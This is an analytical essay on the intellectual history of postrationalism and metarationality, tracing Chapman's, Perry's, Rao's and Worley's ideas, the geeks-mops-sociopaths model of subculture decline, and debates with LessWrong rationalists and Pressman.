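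The resemblance is the clearest sign of Chapman's influence on Ribbonfarm, since Perry quotes him and didn't reach the same conclusion independently. But *What Is Ritual?* and *Ritual Epistemology* came first and don't rely on him, so he most likely gave Perry a good way to describe what she had already been doing. She doesn't seem to have cared much for the name "postrationalism", which she says is "probably" misleading.

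### How a subculture dies

Borrowing in the other direction is easier to establish because Chapman acknowledges it. His *Geeks, MOPs, and sociopaths in subculture evolution* (2015) divides the people in a subculture into three roles. Geeks love the new thing for its own sake, and include the creators who make it and the fanatics who organize everything. Mops (from "member of the public") come to have a good time and contribute as little as they can. Sociopaths come for money, status and sex.

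A few friends might start making music out of recordings of broken elevators. Other enthusiasts soon find them, put up posters and handle the accounts, but this is still only a scene. If people can enjoy the music without caring how the recordings were made, mops arrive, and their numbers turn the scene into a subculture. Geeks welcome them at first, because a bigger audience is flattering and may let a creator or two quit their day jobs.

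But the mops want something less strange, and some creators oblige with friendlier, more conventional songs. The fanatics, who volunteered to support other geeks, end up as unpaid staff for people who would rather talk about sports. They may all quit, and then the subculture collapses. Chapman suggests that about six mops per geek is ideal and more than ten is unworkable, but he offers no data for either number.

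Otherwise the sociopaths move in. They befriend selected creators, dress and talk like them only better, and soon look cooler than them. They also work out how to get real money from the mops, but little of it reaches the creators. After a couple of years the music is no longer new or distinctive, the mops drift away, and the sociopaths take what is left and move on. But Chapman thinks geeks need sociopaths if their invention is ever to be more than a hobby or a brief fad.

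Chapman writes that Rao's "The Gervais Principle" influenced his division of the invaders into mops and sociopaths. In a note, he says he means "sociopath" in Rao's informal sense, not the clinical one. Ribbonfarm's *Full Archive (1,117 posts)* dates the first post in Rao's series to October 7, 2009. The series examines office life through the television comedy *The Office*. In Chapman's summary, Rao divides an organization into the Clueless, who believe in its official mission; the Losers, who want a paycheck and a reasonably pleasant day; and the Sociopaths, who know that the organization is a setting for their own power games. Geeks roughly correspond to the Clueless and mops to the Losers.

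Chapman both borrowed from Rao's theory and changed it. Rao's organizations begin with Sociopaths and end up mostly Clueless, while Chapman's subcultures begin with geeks and end up mostly mops. Chapman also applies the scheme of *Meaningness* to these characters. He thinks the Sociopaths are nihilists, and that geeks are easy to exploit because they are eternalists, who trust that the new thing gives everything in life a purpose. He advises geeks to follow another of Rao's slogans, "Be slightly evil", which means learning some of the sociopaths' tricks. He recommends that they stop believing their project must triumph, but not conclude that it is worthless.

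### Did mops and sociopaths ruin postrationalism?

Worley thinks something like this happened to the postrationalists. In his 2025 talk he says the mops and sociopaths showed up and "kind of diluted the community". He worries it may be ungenerous to label people grifters, and jokingly assures his audience that anyone who would join such a call must be a geek.

His own story supports only part of the diagnosis. He complains that people who had never learned to be rational used postrationality as cover, which sounds like dilution by mops. But he doesn't identify any sociopaths or say what they took. He also gives two explanations that don't require an invasion by either group. He says the Berkeley circle broke up because its members had worked out what they wanted to know and moved on, and the later community grew too big to stay coherent.

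Scott Alexander doubts the model more generally. In Astral Codex Ten's *A Cyclic Theory Of Subcultures*, he calls Chapman's essay "rightfully a classic" but says it doesn't match his experience. He has seen few takeovers by sociopaths, but he has seen groups gradually lose *asabiyyah*, or solidarity, as good people cooperate a little less and eventually turn on one another, each convinced that they alone embody the movement's true spirit.

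Readers on Chapman's own site had other complaints. Several wanted examples, and one wondered whether "sociopath" was just code for people with social or marketing skills that the writer lacked. Another objected that nobody is permanently a creator, a fan or a casual consumer. Chapman had already granted this in a note, where he calls the categories nebulous and says anyone may shift roles.

A reader's comment on *On "Geeks, MOPs, and Sociopaths"*, a LessWrong dialogue that alkjash published in January 2024, defends a version of the model without villains, renaming the roles creators, true fans, fake fans and fake creators. In this version, fake creators may be nice people, and any role may include bad ones. The harm comes from pushing out the creators, because the group then produces less of what it was for. This answers the complaint about the word "sociopath" well, but it doesn't help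 much against Alexander, in whose account groups fall apart through quarrels among their original members. Chapman also expects geeks to end up hating each other, but he blames the strain of supporting mops and manipulation by sociopaths. A movement that never attracted mops or sociopaths and still fell apart through infighting would be a good example for Alexander.

### What TPOT kept

Chapman's essays and vocabulary were still circulating in the 2020s, although the evidence comes from a few well-read people and doesn't show what the average TPOT user had read. eigenrobot, a TPOT figure, ranked Chapman just behind Perry in influence and described *What Is Ritual?* as showing how apparently irrational behavior can be useful in a "meta-rational" sense. Perry didn't use that word in the essay, so eigenrobot was explaining her work in Chapman's terms. The subculture model also lasted, and Worley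 mentioned it in 2025 assuming his listeners knew it.

The taste for religion and "woo" that Burton reported in The New Atlantis is harder to trace. It resembles Perry's interest in ritual more than Chapman's interest in technical work. But Chapman also writes about Buddhism, and people can take up meditation or tarot without reading either of them.

In his talk, Worley suggested that you could perhaps call Chapman the postrationalist version of Yudkowsky, though he didn't think it was "quite there yet". A commenter agreed that Chapman comes closest as a solo figure, but thought Rao was "by far the more successful intellectual scene-creator". Worley replied but didn't discuss the comparison.

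The commenter has a good case. Rao published dozens of other writers on Ribbonfarm and held events where they could meet, while *Meaningness* is one man's book. But Rao himself credits Perry with starting the postrationalist scene on Twitter.

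## Is metarationality the same thing as postrationalism?

Metarationality, as Chapman defines it, is different from postrationalism. It is a skill, while postrationalism is the outlook of a particular group of people, and someone can have either without the other. But Worley and some other postrationalists use the two words interchangeably, and Chapman's early use of "meta-rational" gave them some reason to.

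### What Chapman says

Chapman doesn't mention postrationalism in the two most relevant chapters of the *Eggplant* book, where he defines his terms and explains what goes wrong with rationalism. He may have commented on the label elsewhere, in a podcast or a reply to a reader, and a technical book has no particular reason to discuss a Twitter scene. These chapters therefore don't show whether he accepts or rejects the label.

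The chapters show that Chapman thinks of metarationality as a practical skill. In the Meaningness chapter on definitions, he says the word covers insights he gathered from many unrelated fields. A lab manager who notices that the standard statistical test doesn't suit her samples, and redesigns the measurement, is being metarational even if she has never heard of LessWrong.

Metarationality works with rational methods rather than replacing them, so Chapman expects people who get better at it to get better at finding true beliefs too. He complains that rationalism encourages people to overlook nebulosity and so misuse good methods. His example is the replication crisis, in which many published scientific results failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The example is weaker than he suggests, since pressure to publish would explain a lot of bad research even if no scientist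 held a mistaken theory of rationality.

In the 2017 essay *Ignorant, irrelevant, and inscrutable*, Chapman distinguishes his metarational criticism of rationalism from two others. Irrationalists don't understand that formal methods are often useful, so a rationalist finds them ignorant. Anti-rationalists oppose systematic thinking for aesthetic, political, religious or "spiritual" reasons, which a rationalist finds irrelevant. Metarational critics, whom a rationalist finds inscrutable, argue that rationalism fails at the technical work where it promises the most.

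Philosophers call the complaint that rationalism neglects love, beauty and spirituality the Romantic critique. Chapman says the *Eggplant* book "neither agrees nor disagrees" with it, but the critique is much of what attracts many postrationalists. Burton's report in The New Atlantis describes a man named Vogel who went from rationalism to postrationalism and is enthusiastic about poetry, myth and a quasi-occult school of religious thought called Traditionalism. These interests would not affect how well Vogel chooses a statistical test. Chapman writes about religion elsewhere, so his neutrality reflects the book's scope rather than a lack of interest.

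### Why Worley thinks they are the same

Answering a question during his 2025 talk, *A Short History of Postrationality*, Worley said metarationality and postrationalism are "basically the same thing" and have different names for historical reasons. He suspects others may regret the word "metarationality" as he regrets "postrationality", because it too gives cover to people who never learned to reason systematically.

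Chapman's definition gives some protection against this. If metarationality means selecting and adapting formal methods, a person who can't use any has nothing to select from. But people can still use the word however they like. *Gnostic Rationality*, for example, refers to "what we've lately been calling 'metarationality'" and groups its author's work with that of Chapman and the blogger Kevin Simler. It aims to help friends who understand rationality in theory to know it "gnostically", from the inside, which is a different project from fitting methods to problems.

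The best argument for Worley's view comes from Chapman. In the bridge essay, he called Kegan's stage 5 "meta-rational", and a stage includes a person's relationships and sense of self as well as their technical judgment. Worley's *Outline of Metarationality* follows that broader use. It presents metarationality as a worldview that is mainly worth explaining to people at stage 4, since only they can move to it directly. The word "postrationalism" suggests much the same thing, a worldview that people reach after rationalism. The two are clearly distinct only under the narrower definition in the *Eggplant* book.

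Worley's account of what postrationality did for him shows how much its meaning can differ from that of metarationality. He says its defining feature is "integration", or living out what one understands. As a rationalist he was anxious and depressed, with low self-esteem, and thinking about these problems arguably made them worse. New experiences helped. He now rates his average day at nine out of ten, up from three or four fifteen years ago, though he hasn't measured any of this carefully and gives Buddhism a good share of the credit. It sounds like a real improvement, but it has little to do with the skill Chapman describes, since an engineer could be excellent at choosing methods and still be miserable.

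### Circularity and nebulosity

Worley and Chapman also give different reasons for thinking that rationality isn't enough. The *Outline*'s reason is that justification is circular. To decide which beliefs to trust, a person needs a test, such as whether a belief makes good predictions. If they trust the test because it has worked well so far, they are using the test to justify itself, and if they bring in another test, they need a reason to trust that one too.

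Worley concludes that everyone has to start from a guess. In a comment on *Outline of Metarationality*, he compares two caricatures. The "straw rationalist" makes the guess and is delighted to move on. The "straw postrationalist" calls it "good enough for the moment" and also moves on, but with more lingering doubt. In this account, they differ mostly in mood. Another commenter had suggested that people who can't justify their foundations might as well keep them, but should be less confident in everything they believe. Worley has since said he no longer fully endorses the *Outline*, though he still writes about circularity.

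Chapman's argument from nebulosity is about the world. A rotting eggplant stops being an eggplant gradually, however well justified anyone's beliefs about it are. Chapman writes that rationality would be fully adequate in a world where all objects and properties were perfectly crisp. Worley's problem would remain in that world, because its inhabitants would still need some reason to trust their tests. Conversely, the eggplant would still rot gradually even if a philosopher found an unshakable foundation for knowledge. A reader could therefore accept either argument and reject the other.

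They also lead to different attitudes. Worley wants people to have deep humility about whether they know anything. During the talk he drank from a thermos and wondered aloud whether he was right that it was a thermos. Chapman is much less worried by this sort of question. In another Meaningness chapter he writes that nebulous doesn't mean subjective: an eggplant is a bad way to quench thirst, "and that is not a matter of opinion". He would presumably ask what the thermos was for and be satisfied if it kept the water hot. On whether rationalism is false as an abstract philosophical theory, he writes "Who cares?" He treats problems that rationalists consider philosophical as "practical hassles", which people can manage with social practices and well-made objects.

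Metarationality and postrationalism still overlap a good deal. Neither Chapman nor Worley expects one description of the world to serve every purpose. Chapman thinks the usefulness of a category depends on a person's purposes, and Worley thinks questions about what matters come down to what people care about.

### Is a method for choosing methods just another method?

In the 2017 LessWrong thread about Chapman's essay, Viliam argued that people can't escape a category by putting "meta" in front of it. A program that runs other programs is still a program, and an algorithm that tries several algorithms and keeps the best still has the limits all algorithms have. Likewise, someone who uses several systems needs a way of choosing among them, which is another system. A commenter replied that there is no algorithm for this choice, and that people make it by experience and intuition.

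Viliam's argument works against anyone who claims to have a formal method for choosing formal methods, but Chapman doesn't claim to have one. He regards applying rationality to itself as a rationalist project, and thinks nebulosity makes it impossible. Viliam could answer that people's brains must be running some algorithm when they use intuition. That may be true, but nobody can consciously follow that algorithm, so it isn't a system in Chapman's sense.

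Viliam's follow-up questions are harder to answer. He asks how you decide which approach suits a situation, and how you know when to revise or drop one. "Experience and intuition" is probably true, but it's not much help to a beginner. Chapman planned the last two parts of the *Eggplant* book as practical guides to this. Without them, a reader who has only the definitions must take it largely on trust that there is a learnable skill here.

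Viliam also thought that LessWrong already taught the sensible parts. *Metarationality* quotes a comment in which he lists some of the tools he found in Yudkowsky's Sequences, including Bayes' theorem and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long one's projects will take). He thought metarationalists had little new to add to these. Rationalists also already said that the map is not the territory, and warned each other against following their own rituals blindly.

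Another reader in the thread asked for one belief that metarationalists hold and rationalists don't. After some explanation, they saw only a difference in priorities, but later decided that priorities might matter more than they first thought. Suppose two people agree that no map is perfect. One starts from the scientific map and tries others only when it fails, while the second routinely looks at every problem from several perspectives. Neither has time to examine everything, so they explore different solutions, learn different things and may eventually disagree about a lot. A LessWrong reader could accept this claim, which is more modest than the claim that metarationality is a leap to a new stage.

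### Is Chapman even criticizing LessWrong?

*How can we stop talking past each other*, a LessWrong post, reports a public conversation in which Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who help run LessWrong, said that Chapman hadn't read the site and that his criticism wasn't aimed at its kind of rationality. The post's writer pointed out that Chapman had 220 karma there, meaning points from other users' votes. A commenter replied that another user had over a thousand and still didn't understand what LessWrong was about.

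The same commenter called the dispute an "annoying semantic misunderstanding", arguing that Chapman is attacking the much older philosophical rationalism and that Yudkowsky had already made about 90 percent of his criticisms. The commenter linked to a tweet and said Chapman had explained that his "rationality" has nothing to do with LessWrong. The post's writer answered that Chapman has also written at length against Bayesianism, which is Yudkowsky's position and certainly not Plato's or Kant's. The commenter thought Chapman's target there was still narrower than the Sequences.

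Chapman's texts partly support each side. He says that the first part of the *Eggplant* book roughly follows rationalism from the late 1800s to the 1960s, when in his view it conclusively failed. That supports Habryka and Pace. But he doesn't use "rationalism" to mean only the old school that opposed reason to observation. When a reader insisted on that meaning, Chapman (2017) replied in *Comments on “Rejecting rationality, reinventing religion, reconfiguring the self”* that "rationalism" has different meanings in different contexts, and that people today nearly always take "rationality" to include learning from evidence.

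He also criticizes a defense of probabilistic reasoning that is popular on LessWrong. Such reasoning depends on somewhat arbitrary choices about how to set up a problem. Chapman says that defenders propose trying all the possibilities in parallel, and when someone objects that this is impossible, they say it is still correct in principle. He calls Solomonoff induction "a popular version of this ruse". This idealized procedure considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones, and no real computer can carry it out.

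In a later debate with Chapman, Yudkowsky replied that an ideal can hold even when it isn't useful to think about. Thermodynamics still applies during a tennis match, though a player who thinks about it will probably lose the point. He was happy to choose between "toolbox" thinking and "law" thinking according to circumstances. So he and Chapman agree on much of the practice, but disagree about whether some fixed standard of good reasoning lies behind it. Chapman would say that probability theory can't be such a standard for a question like whether the rotting eggplant is still an eggplant, because there may be no definite fact to assign a probability to.

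Habryka and Pace are therefore right that Chapman's criticism doesn't apply to a rationalist who uses Bayes' theorem when it helps and claims nothing more for it, though it does apply to one who thinks Bayesian reasoning is the ideal that all good thinking approximates.

Worley thinks many rationalists hold something like the stronger view. He says the typical rationalist is "secretly a logical positivist" who believes that enough careful thought could produce a complete and accurate account of the world from first principles. He says they deny this when asked but act as if it were true. He admits that this involves psychologizing people. It may be a fair description of his friends, but it's awkward to argue about, since he predicts that the other person will deny it.

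### Do postrationalists have a thesis?

In a tweet of December 19, 2020, Yudkowsky responded to people who complained that critics had failed to summarize the postrationalist thesis. He asked what thesis they meant and wrote that postrationalists are "way too post to have a shared thesis". This criticism doesn't apply to Chapman, who has set out in some detail which claims about rationality he accepts and which he rejects.

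It does describe the postrationalists fairly well, since some of them define themselves by their history. Qiaochu Yuan, a former mathematics graduate student who had called the rationalist community an unhealthy cult, tweeted in January 2021 that the "esoteric meaning" of "postrationalist" is someone "recovering from the totalizing memes in the rationalist ecosystem". That definition doesn't require any skill at choosing methods, and it excludes the lab manager.

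Both Yudkowsky's tweet and Yuan's appear in *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), the most detailed attack on the movement. The essay is unsigned, but its writer introduces a tweet by John David Pressman as their own earlier work, so Pressman is almost certainly the author. The page is dated December 11, 2021, but one passage treats 2022 as the present and a placeholder reads "stuff happens here don't know what", so he apparently kept working on it and never finished.

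Pressman disagrees with Yudkowsky and thinks three ideas cover about 90 percent of postrationalism: it can be rational to hold irrational beliefs, there are no universal laws of thought or physics, and the LessWrong worldview is too negative and utilitarian. He considers the last objection Buddhist or nearly so.

For the idea about irrational beliefs, he quotes the writer Sonya Mann, who argues that accurate beliefs are useful only where a mistake would harm you, and that elsewhere it is rational to believe whatever is advantageous, including whatever makes a good impression. Pressman grants that telling the truth can hurt you socially. But as a teenager during the 2008 housing crash, he watched adults hurt themselves and their families by refusing to acknowledge problems, and he decided never to live like that. Chapman isn't on Mann's side either, since he recommends metarationality partly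 because it should help people find more true beliefs.

Pressman argues with Chapman by name about universal laws. His example, from Claude Shannon's information theory, is that no code can shorten the record of a long run of fair coin flips on average. Eight flips have 256 equally likely results, and a code that gives some of them shorter names has to give others longer ones. Pressman thinks this limit must hold in any universe worth thinking about. He quotes a passage in which Chapman wonders whether "eldritch abominations" in another galaxy might have better ideas about mathematics than humans do, and says he is pretty sure they don't.

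That is a small disagreement. In the same passage, Chapman names elementary mathematics as a candidate for perfect objectivity, and elsewhere he calls a basic fact about logic absolutely true. He doubts that such proofs can guarantee anything about clouds and eggplants, and a theorem about ideal coins doesn't address that doubt.

Pressman's better argument is that a short rule can replace a great many separate facts. A table showing whether each sixteen-digit string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones fills 136 kilobytes, but a 430-byte program can generate the whole table. Physics and engineering have similarly replaced huge collections of memorized cases with a few principles. This would hardly be possible if all knowledge were local, as Pressman thinks some postrationalists believe. Chapman doesn't believe this, and he praises Newton's theory of gravity for applying equally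 to an apple and an asteroid.

Pressman accuses postrationalists of defending a modest claim, such as that Bayesian methods aren't a complete guide to thinking, and then behaving as if they had proved a wild one. He says people who throw out systems at the first paradox are romantic, not "metarational". He advises using systems wherever they make sense, patching them with other systems when they fail, and beyond that using your head "the old fashioned way". He adds that most of what people do on an ordinary day shouldn't involve systems at all. Chapman could agree with nearly all of this, and he already calls the people Pressman is angry with anti-rationalists.
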